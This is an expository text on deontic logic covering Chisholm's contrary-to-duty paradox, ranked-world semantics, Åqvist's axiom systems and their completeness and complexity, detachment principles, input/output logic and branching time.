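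As van Fraassen explains his version, you ought to do B given A if choosing against B would rule out some value that you could still attain by choosing B. He saw that this seems to recommend gambling. Suppose a man has already lost half his wages at the casino. The best world still open to him is one where he bets the rest and wins it all back, so he ought to keep betting. Hansson's condition has the same result.

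Van Fraassen answers that the value of an outcome must take its likelihood into account, and that a gambler who loses his wages has wronged his dependants even if he would have spent any winnings on them. He is surely right about the gambler. But a world where the gambler bets and wins is a good world, however unlikely. If its improbability lowers its rank, the ranking orders something like risky prospects rather than worlds, and a logician who adopts it needs a theory of how to evaluate those prospects.

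The new condition is also useful when some worlds are incomparable. In *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, Goble (2003) drops totalness, the requirement that any two worlds be comparable, to allow for real conflicts of duty. Visiting Ann satisfies his condition because no world where you don't visit her is at least as good as the one where you do. Not visiting her also satisfies it, because no world where you visit Ann is at least as good as the one where you visit Ben. OA and O¬A are therefore both true. You still have no duty to stay at home, whereas in SDL the conflict would make everything obligatory.

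Logicians who want neither conflicts nor a limit assumption can use a condition due to John Burgess and others, which Parent also surveys. It requires that from every A-world one can reach an A-world at least as good, from which point upwards all A-worlds are B-worlds. The four conditions differ in what they imply about the evening with Ann and Ben:

| Truth condition | What you ought to do |
|---|---|
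| All optimal worlds | everything, including staying at home |
| All maximal worlds | visit one of them |
| Some world from which B holds upwards | visit Ann, and also not visit her |
| Such a world above every A-world | visit one of them |

If the ranking is transitive and total and has best worlds, all four agree for any possible condition. Lewis at first ruled out incomparable worlds in his closely related theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. He later allowed incomparable worlds, but Swanson argues in *On the Treatment of Incomparability in Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics* that the treatment Lewis then endorsed gives the wrong results for a class of examples, and that van Fraassen's theory has the same problem.

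### Where the ranking comes from

The truth condition determines which duties follow from a ranking of worlds, but it does not supply the ranking. Lewis deliberately left open the nature, source and justification of the values behind the ranking because he wanted to study only their structure.

This leaves a gap in Chisholm's example. His sentences require the world where Jones goes and tells his neighbours to be the best, and silence to be better than a false announcement if he stays at home. The world where he goes without telling them can be anywhere below the top. Five total rankings meet these requirements, and they do not all give Jones the same duty if he does not tell his neighbours. In the model above, (h, ¬t) and (¬h, ¬t) have the same rank, so O(h/¬t) is false, and Jones could escape his duty to help by not telling them. If (h, ¬t) ranked lower, he would have a duty to stay at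 home. The sensible ranking puts (h, ¬t) higher because the neighbours would rather have unannounced help than none, but we know this from the purpose of the rules, not from Chisholm's sentences.

One could try to compute the ranking from the rules. Prakken and Sergot suggest, as a rough idea, that a world is better the more obligations it satisfies. In Chisholm's example, (h, t) violates no obligations, (h, ¬t) and (¬h, ¬t) violate one each, and (¬h, t) violates two. These counts match the ranks in the table, including the unfortunate tie. Giving the duty to help more weight than the duty to announce it would break the tie in the right direction, but someone would have to choose the weights.

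Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen suggested instead that the best worlds where something has gone wrong are those that most resemble perfect worlds. Lewis doubted this, writing that festering lilies may smell worse than weeds but are no less similar to perfect lilies than weeds are. Chisholm's example supports him. A Jones who announces his visit but stays at home resembles the perfect Jones in one more respect than a Jones who does neither, but acts worse.

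Van Fraassen assigned each world a set of values instead of a single value, and ranked the values. Lewis thought this might be because values are too diverse to combine into one total, but asked whether they would then also be too diverse to rank. Lewis let the ranking vary from world to world, since what is better may depend on the facts. For example, if the neighbours are asleep and a telephone call would frighten them, going to them without calling first may be best.

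Another worry is that nobody could compare two worlds that differ in infinitely many respects. Spohn argued that in a sense Hansson's logic does not require such comparisons. Lewis's finite models suggest why. A formula has only finitely many parts, and to test it we need only compare worlds that differ in which of those parts are true.

Spohn did accept one objection to DSDL3. According to his abstract, the system has a real inadequacy whose only remedy is to add time and restrict the semantics to obligations about the future. He did not work out this remedy formally. The four-world model contains no times, so it cannot distinguish a case where Jones can still set out from one where he has left it too late, and Oh is true in both.

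## Axioms and proof procedures for ranked worlds

Hansson's truth condition determines which formulas are valid (true in every world of every model) but gives no procedure for finding them. Åqvist supplied axioms from which one can derive valid formulas line by line. His systems E, F and G reconstruct Hansson's DSDL1, DSDL2 and DSDL3, and Parent studied a fourth system between F and G. In each system one can derive every formula derivable in the weaker ones, along with some that are not.

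Åqvist's language has an operator □ alongside dyadic obligation. □A ("A is settled") is true when A holds in every world of the model, and ◇A ("A is possible") is true when A holds in at least one. E contains propositional logic and the modal logic S5, whose axioms for □ include □A → A. It has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from a theorem A infer □A. The other six axioms concern obligation (↔ means "if and only if"):

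| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| COK | O(B → C/A) → (O(B/A) → O(C/A)) | SDL's principle K holds under any fixed condition |
| Id | O(A/A) | given A, A ought to be the case |
| Sh | O(C/A and B) → O(B → C/A) | part of a duty's condition can move into its content |
| Ext | □(A ↔ B) → (O(C/A) ↔ O(C/B)) | conditions that hold in the same worlds bring the same duties |
| Nec | □A → O(A/B) | whatever is settled is obligatory under any condition |
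| Abs | O(B/A) → □O(B/A) | conditional duties are the same in every world |

For example, these axioms yield Jones's duty to tell his neighbours, which held in the four-world model of Chisholm's example:

1. O(h/⊤) (the primary obligation)
2. O(t/h) (the according-to-duty obligation)
3. O(t/⊤ and h) (from 2 by Ext, since "h" and "⊤ and h" hold in the same worlds)
4. O(h → t/⊤) (from 3 by Sh)
5. O(t/⊤) (from 1 and 4 by COK)

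Id looks like the most dubious axiom. One of its instances is that Smith ought to murder Jones, given that he murders him. Under Hansson's truth condition, this only means that the best worlds with a murder are worlds with a murder. Logicians have often argued about the axiom, and Parent lists Hansson, Prakken and Sergot among its defenders. Id is harmless as long as the logic doesn't also have unrestricted factual detachment, which drops the condition once it comes true. With both, every fact would be obligatory, including Smith's murder of Jones if he commits it.

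Abs rules out Lewis's option of letting the ranking vary from world to world. So if Jones ought not to telephone neighbours who are asleep, a drafter working in E has to include "the neighbours are asleep" in the condition of the duty.

### From E to G

E allows the committee whose majority votes run in a circle, so that no world is best and everything is obligatory. F excludes it with one more axiom:

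(◇A and O(B/A)) → P(B/A)

Under this axiom, whatever is obligatory under a possible condition is also permitted under it, so duties under a possible condition cannot conflict. The axiom also makes □ redundant. Goble showed that in F, □A is equivalent to O(⊥/¬A), where ⊥ is a contradiction, because a contradiction is obligatory only under a condition that no world satisfies. The equivalence fails in E, where the circular committee makes contradictions obligatory under a possible condition too.

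Now suppose a fourth member joins the committee and ranks the worlds a, b, c. A majority still prefers a to b and b to c, but a and c tie. World a is the only best world, since b loses to a and c loses to b. So a ought to come about, and b ought not to. But given that b does not come about, c is as good as a, and a is no longer obligatory. Complying with one duty has cancelled another, and F permits this. The system F+(CM) forbids it by adding a principle called cautious monotony:

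(O(C/A) and O(B/A)) → O(B/A and C)

G goes further and requires only that C be permitted:

(P(C/A) and O(B/A)) → O(B/A and C)

This is rational monotony, the limited form of strengthening that holds when betterness is transitive and total. Åqvist's axiom for G is a variant due to Spohn, and the two are equivalent given the axioms of E.

The ranking for the debtor with three possible times to pay falls between these two systems. It satisfies cautious monotony but not rational monotony. Rational monotony fails because he is permitted not to pay at noon, but if he doesn't, he no longer has a duty to pay by 12:30.

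### Matching systems to rankings

A system is sound for a class of models if every formula it proves is valid in that class, and complete if it proves every formula valid in that class. Soundness is usually easy to check, one axiom at a time. Completeness is harder to show because it requires a countermodel for every formula the system cannot prove.

The table lists the system that Parent reports as sound and complete for each set of conditions on betterness. "Limited" means the limit assumption holds. "Smooth" means every A-world is either one of the best A-worlds or strictly worse than one of them. The four-member committee is limited but not smooth, because only b is better than c, and b is not best.

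| Conditions on betterness | "Best" means maximal | "Best" means optimal |
|---|---|---|
| none | E | E |
| reflexive, or total | E | E |
| limited | F | F |
| smooth | F+(CM) | F+(CM) |
| transitive | E | open in 2021 |
| transitive and limited | F | G |
| transitive and smooth | F+(CM) | G |
| transitive, total and smooth | G | G |

Parent mentions a candidate for the open case, which adds Spohn's axiom and a principle of transitivity for permissions to E. Under this principle, if A is permitted given "A or B", and B is permitted given "B or C", then A is permitted given "A or C". He showed that the candidate is sound but did not establish whether it is complete.

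Totalness, the requirement that any two worlds be comparable, adds nothing to the system E. Parent proves this in *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F* by replacing each world with infinitely many copies, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Copy n of world a is at least as good as copy m of world b if a was at least as good as b, or if n is at least as large as m. Any two copies are comparable, since one number is always at least as large as the other. But the new comparisons never make a copy optimal unless its original was, because every other world has copies with higher numbers.

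If you promised the same evening to both Ann and Ben, and "best" means optimal, neither visit is best because the two are incomparable. After the copying, every Ann-world is comparable with every Ben-world, but each Ann-world is worse than the Ben-worlds with higher numbers, and each Ben-world is worse than the Ann-worlds with higher numbers. There is still no optimal world, and the same duties hold. So any formula that fails in some model also fails in a total one. Requiring reflexivity adds no valid formulas either, since every total relation is reflexive.

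The table also bears on the dispute over whether betterness is transitive. If "best" means maximal, adding transitivity changes the logic only when betterness is also total. Someone who doubts that all worlds are comparable therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute to decide which formulas are valid.

Proving these results took about forty years. Spohn proved weak completeness for DSDL3 in 1975, in Hansson's narrow language. Weak completeness concerns only valid formulas, while strong completeness also covers whatever follows from a set of premises, even an infinite one. Åqvist had a completeness proof for G, but Jörg Hansen showed in 1999 that its method fails for strong completeness, which Parent proved in 2008 by a different method.

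Åqvist also conjectured that a set of axioms was complete for DSDL2, in a language with an operator for "is one of the best A-worlds". Mohammad Ardeshir and Fatemeh Nabavi refuted the conjecture in 2006 with a valid formula that the axioms do not prove. The formula means that a world among both the best A-worlds and the best B-worlds is among the best worlds where A or B holds. Parent showed in 2009 that adding this formula makes the axioms complete. Åqvist had also left completeness open for E and F, and Parent settled both cases, for maximal and for optimal worlds.

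Åqvist's systems do not match Hansson's exactly. Hansson counted every consistent statement as possible, whereas a model for F or G may treat some consistent statements as impossible. This suits contrary-to-duty reasoning, where it may be too late for Jones to go even though his going is logically consistent.

### Rational monotony under two readings of "best"

If "best" means optimal, Parent needs only transitivity to prove rational monotony. Suppose that, given A, C is permitted and B is obligatory. Suppose also, for contradiction, that B is not obligatory given "A and C". Then B is false in some world x that is optimal among the worlds where A and C hold.

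1. B holds in every optimal A-world, so x is not an optimal A-world. There is therefore an A-world y such that x is not at least as good as y.
2. C is permitted given A, so C holds in some optimal A-world z.
3. A and C both hold in z, and x is optimal among such worlds, so x is at least as good as z.
4. z is an optimal A-world, so z is at least as good as y.
5. By transitivity, x is at least as good as y, which contradicts line 1.

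The proof fails at line 3 if "best" means maximal. It then follows only that z is not strictly better than x, and the two may be incomparable. The choice of buses is based on Parent's countermodel. In world a you take the early bus to Ann, in b the late bus to Ann, and in c the late bus to Ben. World a is better than b, and no other two worlds are comparable. Let q mean "you take the late bus" and r "you arrive on time". The maximal worlds are a and c, so r is obligatory and q is permitted. But the maximal q-worlds are b and c, and r is false in b.

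This ranking is transitive because it contains only one comparison. If c and a were comparable, the counterexample would fail. If a were better than c, q would not be permitted. If c were at least as good as a, it would also be better than b, and r would hold in the only maximal world with q.

The debtor's case has the same structure as this model. Let a be paying at noon, b paying at one and c paying at half past, so that q means "not at noon" and r means "by half past". The only difference is that half past was as good as each of the other times in the debtor's case, but is incomparable with them in this model. The maximal worlds are the same either way, so the debtor's ranking can be described as intransitive or as transitive with gaps, and we cannot tell from his duties which description is right.

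### Searching for a proof or a countermodel

Axioms are a poor tool for finding proofs because proving C by the rule "from B and B → C infer C" requires finding a suitable B, and C doesn't limit the choices. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent 2022) gives a calculus for E that instead breaks down the formula to be proved.

The calculus works with sequents. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if everything in the list Γ is true, something in the list Δ is true. To refute it, one needs a world where everything in Γ is true and everything in Δ is false. A hypersequent is a row of sequents, and during a search each of them describes one world of a possible countermodel. The main rules, read as instructions for building the countermodel, are:

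- To make O(B/A) false, add a world where A is true and B is false, and record that no better world makes A true.
- To make O(B/A) true, ensure one of three things at every world: A is false, B is true, or some better world makes A true. The search branches here.
- Where a branch calls for a better world, add one that respects whatever the search has recorded about better worlds.
- To make □A true, make A true in every world. To make it false, add a world where A is false.

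A branch closes when a basic proposition has to be both true and false in the same world. If every branch closes, there is no countermodel, and the completed search is a proof. If no rule can add anything new to an open branch, its worlds form a countermodel.

The search ends because the rules use only parts of the original formula, plus the records about better worlds. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that the calculus does not need the "cut" rule, which allows a proof to use a lemma that may contain unrelated formulas. They then refine the calculus so that it never repeats a step that adds no information.

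They test it on the gentle murder. With m for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "he murders him gently", the premises are O(¬m/⊤), O(g/m), □(g → m) and m. One branch of the search goes as follows:

1. Start with a world where m is true.
2. O(g/m) requires that m is false, that g is true, or that there is a better world with a murder. Make g true.
3. O(¬m/⊤) requires that m is false or that there is a better world of some kind. Since m is true, add a better world.
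4. In the new world, make m false. Since g → m is settled, g has to be false too.

No rule adds anything further, so the premises are consistent. The resulting model has two worlds, one with a gentle murder and a better one with no murder.

Consistency alone does not show that Smith has no duty to murder Jones, because E allows conflicting duties. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore run a second search, which finds a model where O(g/m), □(g → m) and m are true but Om is false. This model has the same two worlds as the first, but neither is better than the other. The first model would also have worked, since there is no murder in its best world.

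### The cost of deciding validity

An exhaustive search for a countermodel always gives an answer, but it could take too long to be useful, depending on how large a countermodel has to be. In his survey, Parent showed that all four systems are decidable, using models with up to 2ⁿ worlds for a formula with n parts. These models specify directly which worlds are best under each condition, and he left open whether finite rankings would also be enough.

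For E, Ciabattoni and colleagues reduced the bound from exponential to polynomial. Validity in E is therefore in the class co-NP, which means that every invalid formula has a countermodel that a computer can check in polynomial time. F was harder, because its calculus produced no countermodels and gave only an exponential bound. An older method by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern covers F+(CM) and G but relies on transitivity and smoothness.

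Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, cuts a countermodel of any size down to a small one for all four systems. He keeps one world where the whole formula is false, and one witness for each obligation or □-formula in it that fails. This keeps every false formula false, but it may also make a true obligation false. If a world was not a best A-world only because a better A-world existed, removing the better one makes it a best A-world, and it may violate an obligation that held given A.

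So each world he keeps needs some better worlds, which may need better worlds in turn. In E, he can end this regress by arranging the worlds in a circle. F does not allow circles, so he builds a chain. He lists the conditions of all the obligations in the formula and picks a best world among those that satisfy at least one of them. He then crosses off the conditions that world satisfies and repeats this with the remaining conditions until no world satisfies any of them. Each world in the chain is worse than the ones before it. If a world needs a better one that satisfies some condition, that condition has already been crossed off, so an earlier world satisfies it.

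The number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length, and validity is co-NP-complete in all four systems. Validity in ordinary propositional logic is also co-NP-complete, and no polynomial-time method for it is known.

Rozplokhas also shows that finite models are enough to determine the valid formulas of each system when "best" means maximal. The betterness relation in these models can be any relation for E, but it must be acyclic for F, transitive for F+(CM), and transitive and total for G. The result does not extend to infinite sets of premises, some of which are true only in models with infinitely many worlds.

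These conditions can be written in propositional logic, so a SAT solver, which looks for assignments that make a propositional formula true, can search for the countermodel. Logicians can already test formulas of E in the general-purpose theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. For a formula with ten conditional obligations, each under a different condition, and no □, a countermodel in F+(CM) needs to keep at most eleven worlds, each with a chain of up to ten better ones, which makes at most 121 worlds. Transitivity takes one clause for every triple of worlds, or about 1.8 million clauses. A modern solver can handle that many, but the number of clauses can grow with the sixth power of the formula's length, so a long legal code would need a more compact encoding.

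## Detachment: from a conditional duty to an unconditional one

A conditional duty is of little use to Jones unless he can get from it to a duty he has now. Following Patricia Greenspan, Loewer and Belzer call the rules for this step detachment principles, because they separate a duty from its condition. There are two of them:

- Factual detachment: from A and O(B/A), infer OB.
- Deontic detachment: from OA and O(B/A), infer OB.

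Factual detachment requires the condition to be true, and deontic detachment requires it to be obligatory. Each sounds reasonable by itself. If you ought to apologise given that you break your promise, and you do break it, then it follows by factual detachment that you ought to apologise. If Jones ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbours given that he goes, then it follows by deontic detachment that he ought to tell them.

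A logic with both rules brings Chisholm's contradiction back, even with the two-place operator. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, derive it from O(h/⊤), O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h:

1. Oh (from O(h/⊤) by factual detachment, since ⊤ is always true)
2. Ot (from 1 and O(t/h) by deontic detachment)
3. O¬t (from ¬h and O(¬t/¬h) by factual detachment)
4. O(t and ¬t) (from 2 and 3, by combining the two duties)

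Giving up deontic detachment blocks line 2, but it does not help with the gentle murder case, where factual detachment alone yields both a duty not to murder and a duty to murder gently. Together, these duties require Smith to murder Jones gently without murdering him.

### What ranked worlds allow

Semantics that rank worlds validate deontic detachment. *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* gives a short proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that OA and O(B/A) are true but OB is false.

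1. Since OB is false, B is false in some world w that is among the best of all.
2. Since OA is true, A is true in w.
3. No restriction to fewer worlds can make w worse, so w is also among the best A-worlds.
4. Since O(B/A) is true, B is true in w, which contradicts line 1.

The proof works whether "best" means maximal or optimal, and it does not need betterness to be transitive.

Factual detachment fails in the four-world model of Chisholm's example. If Jones stays at home, ¬h and O(¬t/¬h) are both true, but O¬t is false, because his staying at home does not change which world is best. If factual detachment were added to Åqvist's systems, and Jones stayed at home in even one possible world, he would have a duty not to tell his neighbours he is coming even in worlds where he goes, because duties in those systems are the same in every world.

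This leaves a dilemma. Without factual detachment, the logic yields no advice for Jones's actual situation. Loewer and Belzer object that what happens in the best worlds may be irrelevant to what someone ought to do in a far from perfect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what the point of such conditionals is if we can never detach anything from them. But with unrestricted factual detachment, the fact that a man is going to kill his mother gives him a duty to kill her gently, even if he could still refrain from killing her.

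*Normative Requirements* accepts the first horn. Suppose Mary and John both believe, without any evidence, that it is raining, but only Mary also believes that it is precipitating. Both are at fault, but Mary is at least consistent. To explain the difference, we need only say that John violates a conditional requirement that Mary satisfies. We need not add that Mary ought to believe it is precipitating, since she isn't justified in believing that either.

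The same approach works for judging Jones afterwards. If he stays at home and says nothing, he breaks one duty, and if he also tells his neighbours he is coming, he breaks a conditional duty too. The approach is less helpful while Jones is still deciding whether to call. He has a duty to tell them he is coming and a duty not to tell them if he stays at home, and he still has to work out which one to act on.

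### Detaching only from settled facts

A popular compromise is to detach a duty only when its condition is settled, meaning that it is no longer open to change:

(□A and O(B/A)) → OB

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this kind of restriction to Greenspan and Judith Decew. Decew argues that as long as you can still keep your promise, you ought to keep it, and if you keep it, you should not apologise. So the fact that you are going to break it does not yet give you a duty to apologise.

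Loewer and Belzer give another reason not to detach from conditions that are merely true. Arabella ought to visit her grandmother and to call ahead. Suppose that visiting without calling would be worse than doing neither, and that Arabella is not going to call, although she still could. Unrestricted factual detachment then gives her a duty not to buy a train ticket for the trip, so her neglecting to call excuses her from visiting.

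The restricted rule is valid in ranked worlds because, if A is true in every world, the best A-worlds are the best worlds. Similarly, if A is certain, the probability of B given A equals the probability of B. This comparison also answers part of the Stanford Encyclopedia's complaint that the two-place operator turns an ordinary "if" and an ordinary "ought" into an unexplained idiom. Conditional probability is useful even though one cannot detach from a condition that merely happens to be true.

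The difficulty is that the broken duty disappears. If it is now too late for Jones to go, we remove the two worlds where he goes from the model. Only (¬h, ¬t) and (¬h, t) remain, and the first is better. He says nothing in the best world, so O¬t is true, as it should be. But he also stays at home there, so Oh is false and O¬h is true. His failure to go is therefore not a violation in this model, and he even does his duty by staying at home.

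| Worlds in the model | Going | Telling | Is the breach on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | Oh | Ot | yes, if he stays at home |
| only those where he stays at home | O¬h | O¬t | no |

So the model that records the breach gives the wrong result about the telephone call, and switching to the model that corrects this loses the record of the breach. Parent and van der Torre call the failure to record a breach the violation detection problem. They want O(B/A) to imply O(B/A and ¬B), because a driver who is speeding still has a duty to obey the speed limit. Ranked worlds cannot satisfy this requirement, as the failure of O(h/¬h) showed.

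Loewer and Belzer accept that whatever is settled is obligatory, and they admit that this sounds odd. On their account, it now ought to be that Hitler murdered millions of people, because nobody can change it. Following Richmond Thomason, they reply that this "ought" is for deliberation, where only the options still open matter. For judging what someone did, they add a second operator for what was obligatory before the fact was settled. By that operator, Jones ought to have gone, so his failure to go counts as a violation again, but this solution requires a logic that represents times.

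Their logic also keeps a single ranking of all possible histories, including those that are no longer attainable. An agent's duty at any moment is to bring about one of the best histories that remain. This requires that there be a best one, which they call an excellent reason to accept the limit assumption. Conditional duties come from the full ranking, so detaching from a settled condition is no longer safe, because something else may also be settled.

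Loewer and Belzer illustrate this with the Riggs case, in which a man murdered his grandfather, who had left him money in a valid will. Given a valid will, the heir ought to inherit, and the validity of the will was settled. But the murder was also settled, and the court decided that he ought not to inherit. Loewer and Belzer therefore require a further premise, that A is "ethically sufficient" for B. A is ethically sufficient for B if, whenever A is settled and B is still possible, B has the same status (obligatory, forbidden or neither) whatever else is settled. The valid will was not ethically sufficient for the inheritance, because the murder changed whether the heir ought to inherit.

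The extra premise is a value judgement. Loewer and Belzer use this point to argue against John Searle's attempt to derive an "ought" merely from the fact that someone made a promise. Even if promises create obligations by definition, the promiser ought to keep this promise only if nothing else outweighs it. Anyone who applies a legal code to a case has to make the same judgement, and the logic only shows where the judgement is needed.

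The restriction to settled facts works best when the breach is over. It works less well for Chisholm's Jones, who can still go when he has to decide whether to telephone. At that time ¬h is not settled, so he still has a duty to tell them he is coming. Decew would presumably say that this is correct, since Jones ought to go and to tell them. But if he tells them and doesn't go, he ends up in the worst of the four worlds.

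### Counterfactual conditionals

Peter Mott proposed in 1973 that the "if" in a conditional duty is a counterfactual. The formula A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be the case", and on the usual account it is true when B holds in the A-worlds most similar to the actual one. Chisholm's sentences become Oh, h □→ Ot, ¬h □→ O¬t and ¬h. No world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if A is true, A □→ OB implies OB. Factual detachment therefore holds without restriction, and Jones ought not to tell them. Deontic detachment fails, so there is no contradiction.

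The translation also keeps the four sentences independent, since a counterfactual, unlike h → Ot, does not become true just because its condition is false.

James Tomberlin objected in 1981 that the wording of the second sentence, "it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them", puts the whole conditional inside the duty. That gives O(h □→ t), and the contradiction returns:

1. O¬t follows from ¬h and ¬h □→ O¬t.
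2. In any ideal world, h is true (by Oh) and t is false (by line 1).
3. In the same world, h □→ t is true (by the second sentence).
4. Since h is true there and that world is most similar to itself, t is true there as well.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is not conclusive, because both readings of the second sentence are reasonable and we should avoid a reading that makes the set contradictory. Choosing a reading on that basis is fair when interpreting a speaker, but it is a poor way to translate a code. It also violates the last of Carmo and Jones's requirements, because the form of one rule would depend on the others.

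Moving the duty outside the conditional in the third sentence too, as O(¬h □→ ¬t), avoids the contradiction but gets the truth conditions wrong. In an ideal world Jones has announced his visit. The most similar worlds where he does not go may well be ones where he has already announced it, in which case the sentence is false. *Normative Requirements* gives the example of a saint. If you sin, you ought to repent. But a saint might sin only if she were a very different person, and that person might not repent. Then it is false that she would repent if she sinned, although she is just as she ought to be.

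Mott's version has two further problems. The first is one that Loewer and Belzer raise against a similar logic by Azizah al-Hibri, in which Arabella never has a duty to call her grandmother, even while she can still make the trip. Likewise, Jones never has a duty to tell his neighbours if he is not going to go. The second is that the proposal does not resolve the gentle murder paradox. "If Smith were to murder Jones, he ought to do it gently" implies the material conditional m → Og, and every step of Forrester's derivation is then valid.

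### Giving facts priority by default

*Conditional Obligation*, a 1983 Toronto dissertation, rejects both Mott's unrestricted rule and Greenspan's time-based restriction. It makes detachment depend on both the truth and the normative status of the sentences involved. Daniel Bonevac's 1998 proposal allows both kinds of detachment but lets one override the other.

Bonevac uses a default conditional, A > B, which is true when B holds in all normal A-worlds. One may infer B from A and A > B unless there is information to the contrary. Chisholm's sentences become Oh, O(h > t), ¬h > O¬t and ¬h. The first two alone support Ot, and the last two alone support O¬t. Given all four, factual detachment takes precedence, and only O¬t follows.

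The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this confuses violation with defeat, since Jones has failed to fulfil his duties and nothing has overridden them. Prakken and Sergot's cottage regulations showed how serious this confusion can be, but Bonevac's treatment of Chisholm's case is less vulnerable to the objection. The duty to go is a premise, so it survives, and Jones's breach of it still counts as a violation. Only the derived duty to tell disappears. It is far from obvious that Jones, if he stays at home, commits a second wrong by not announcing a visit he was never going to make.

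The gentle murder case is harder for this approach too. The duty not to murder is a premise there, not a result of deontic detachment, so giving factual detachment precedence over it does not resolve the conflict. If obligation is closed under consequence, the duty not to murder implies a duty not to murder gently. That second duty looks like information to the contrary, in which case the default would not apply and Smith would get no advice on how to proceed.

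### Norms as rules

All these proposals treat conditional duties as sentences that can be true or false. In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003), David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre say they think this is a mistake. In their view, people can obey a norm, break it, or criticise it by the standard of another norm, but it makes no sense to call it true. Philosophers had noticed in the 1930s that logicians were ignoring this distinction between norms and sentences that can be true or false.

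In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under it. A code is a set of such pairs. The facts go in as input and duties come out as output. In the version that matters here, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the input and everything that follows from it logically.
2. Collect the requirement x of every norm (a, x) whose condition is among these.
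3. Add the requirements to the input and repeat, in case they bring further norms into play.
4. The output is all the requirements collected, together with whatever follows from them.

Step 2 is factual detachment and step 3 is deontic detachment. The input does not automatically reappear in the output, so there is no counterpart to Åqvist's axiom Id.

Chisholm's norms are (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), and the input is ¬h. The first and third norms apply immediately and yield h and ¬t. Feeding h back in as input triggers the second norm, which yields t. The output now contains both t and ¬t, from which every formula follows.

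Makinson and van der Torre's remedy, which they developed in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), comes from the logic of belief change. Someone who learns that their beliefs cannot all be true tries to give up no more of them than necessary. Similarly, the constrained version looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input, and uses only those. Parent and van der Torre (2015), in *Constrained I/O logics*, work through Chisholm's case:

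1. Any set that contains (⊤, h) has h in its output, which contradicts the input ¬h. So (⊤, h) has to go.
2. The other two norms can stay together. The input makes (¬h, ¬t) apply and yields ¬t, while nothing brings (h, t) into play.
3. The only largest set is therefore {(h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}, and its output is ¬t with its consequences.

Jones ought not to tell his neighbours. If the input is h instead, all three norms can stay, and the output is that he ought to go and to tell them. The method also handles repeated breaches. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, to apologise if you do not, and to be ashamed if you do neither. If the input is that you break the promise, the output is that you ought to apologise. If the input adds that you do not apologise, the output is that you ought to be ashamed.

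The output still does not record the breach. It is designed never to contradict the input, so it cannot contain a duty that Jones has broken according to the input facts. But the calculation only sets (⊤, h) aside, and the norm stays in the code. A separate check can list every norm in the code whose condition holds and whose requirement is false. If Jones stays at home and says nothing, (⊤, h) is the only norm on that list. The breach is easier to identify here than in the two-world model above, where no trace of the duty remained.

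One doubt Makinson and van der Torre raise about their own approach is that the result depends on how the drafter words the code. In their variant of the cottage regulations, there must be neither a fence nor a dog, and if there is a dog, there must be both a fence and a warning sign. Suppose there is a dog. If the first rule is a single norm, it has to be dropped because it contradicts the input, and the output is a fence and a sign. If the drafter splits it into "no fence" and "no dog", only "no dog" contradicts the input. But "no fence" conflicts with the rule requiring a fence, so there are two largest sets of norms that can be kept, and their outputs are opposite. One can then keep only what the two outputs have in common, or accept either of them, but neither choice gives the clear answer of the unsplit code.

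Without the rule about dogs, the single norm causes the opposite problem. The presence of a dog removes the whole norm, including the ban on fences, which has nothing to do with the dog. Splitting the norm would save that ban. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting all norms in advance, but say that it "looks suspiciously like hacking". A legislator, at least, can avoid the problem by putting separate duties in separate clauses.

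One could also try to repair the logic earlier, by dropping or weakening the principle that a norm applies under any condition stronger than its own. In the unconstrained version, this principle makes (⊤, h) apply even when Jones stays at home. Makinson and van der Torre consider it heavy-handed to drop the principle entirely, since it is often justified. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* replaces it with a weaker one, related to the rational monotony of ranked worlds.

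Their last doubt brings back the question of what is settled. They suggest that norms which contradict the input should go if the input is unalterable, but perhaps not if it is true and could still change. So suppose that Jones is not going but still could, and require only that the output not contradict itself. Any two of Chisholm's three norms then pass the test, and all three together fail it. The three largest sets have these outputs:

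| Norms kept | Output |
|---|---|
| (⊤, h) and (h, t) | he goes and tells them |
| (⊤, h) and (¬h, ¬t) | he goes and does not tell them |
| (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t) | he does not tell them |

All three outputs require that Jones goes or does not tell them he is coming. This is sensible advice while he is deciding whether to call, because it rules out only the worst of the four worlds, in which he tells them he is coming and does not go. But it is weak, since he can comply by staying at home and not telling them, and his duty to go no longer follows. To get a stronger requirement, we have to decide whether his staying at home is a fixed fact or a choice he can still reverse, and the norms do not determine which it is.

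## Attaching times and actions to duties

At noon Jones can still set out, but by midnight it is too late, and his staying at home is a fixed fact. In a logic with dates, he can therefore have one duty at noon and the opposite duty at midnight without contradiction. This solution best suits the promise example, in which you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays.

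### Branching time

Most logics of this kind represent time as a tree. A path from the root to the tip of a branch is a history, or one complete course of events. The histories that run through a given moment agree on everything up to that moment but may differ afterwards. As time passes, choices and accidents cut off branches. Whatever is true in every remaining history is settled. This includes the past, the present and some of the future.

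The promise example has four histories, since you either help or do not, and then either apologise or do not. The best is the one where you help and do not apologise. Among those where you do not help, the better one is the one where you apologise. At any moment, you ought to do what you do in the best histories that are still open:

| Time | Histories still open | What you ought to do |
|---|---|---|
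| Monday | all four | help on Friday and not apologise on Saturday |
| Friday, if you have helped | the two where you help | not apologise on Saturday |
| Friday, if it is too late to help | the two where you do not help | apologise on Saturday |
| Saturday, if you did not help | the same two, until you part | apologise |

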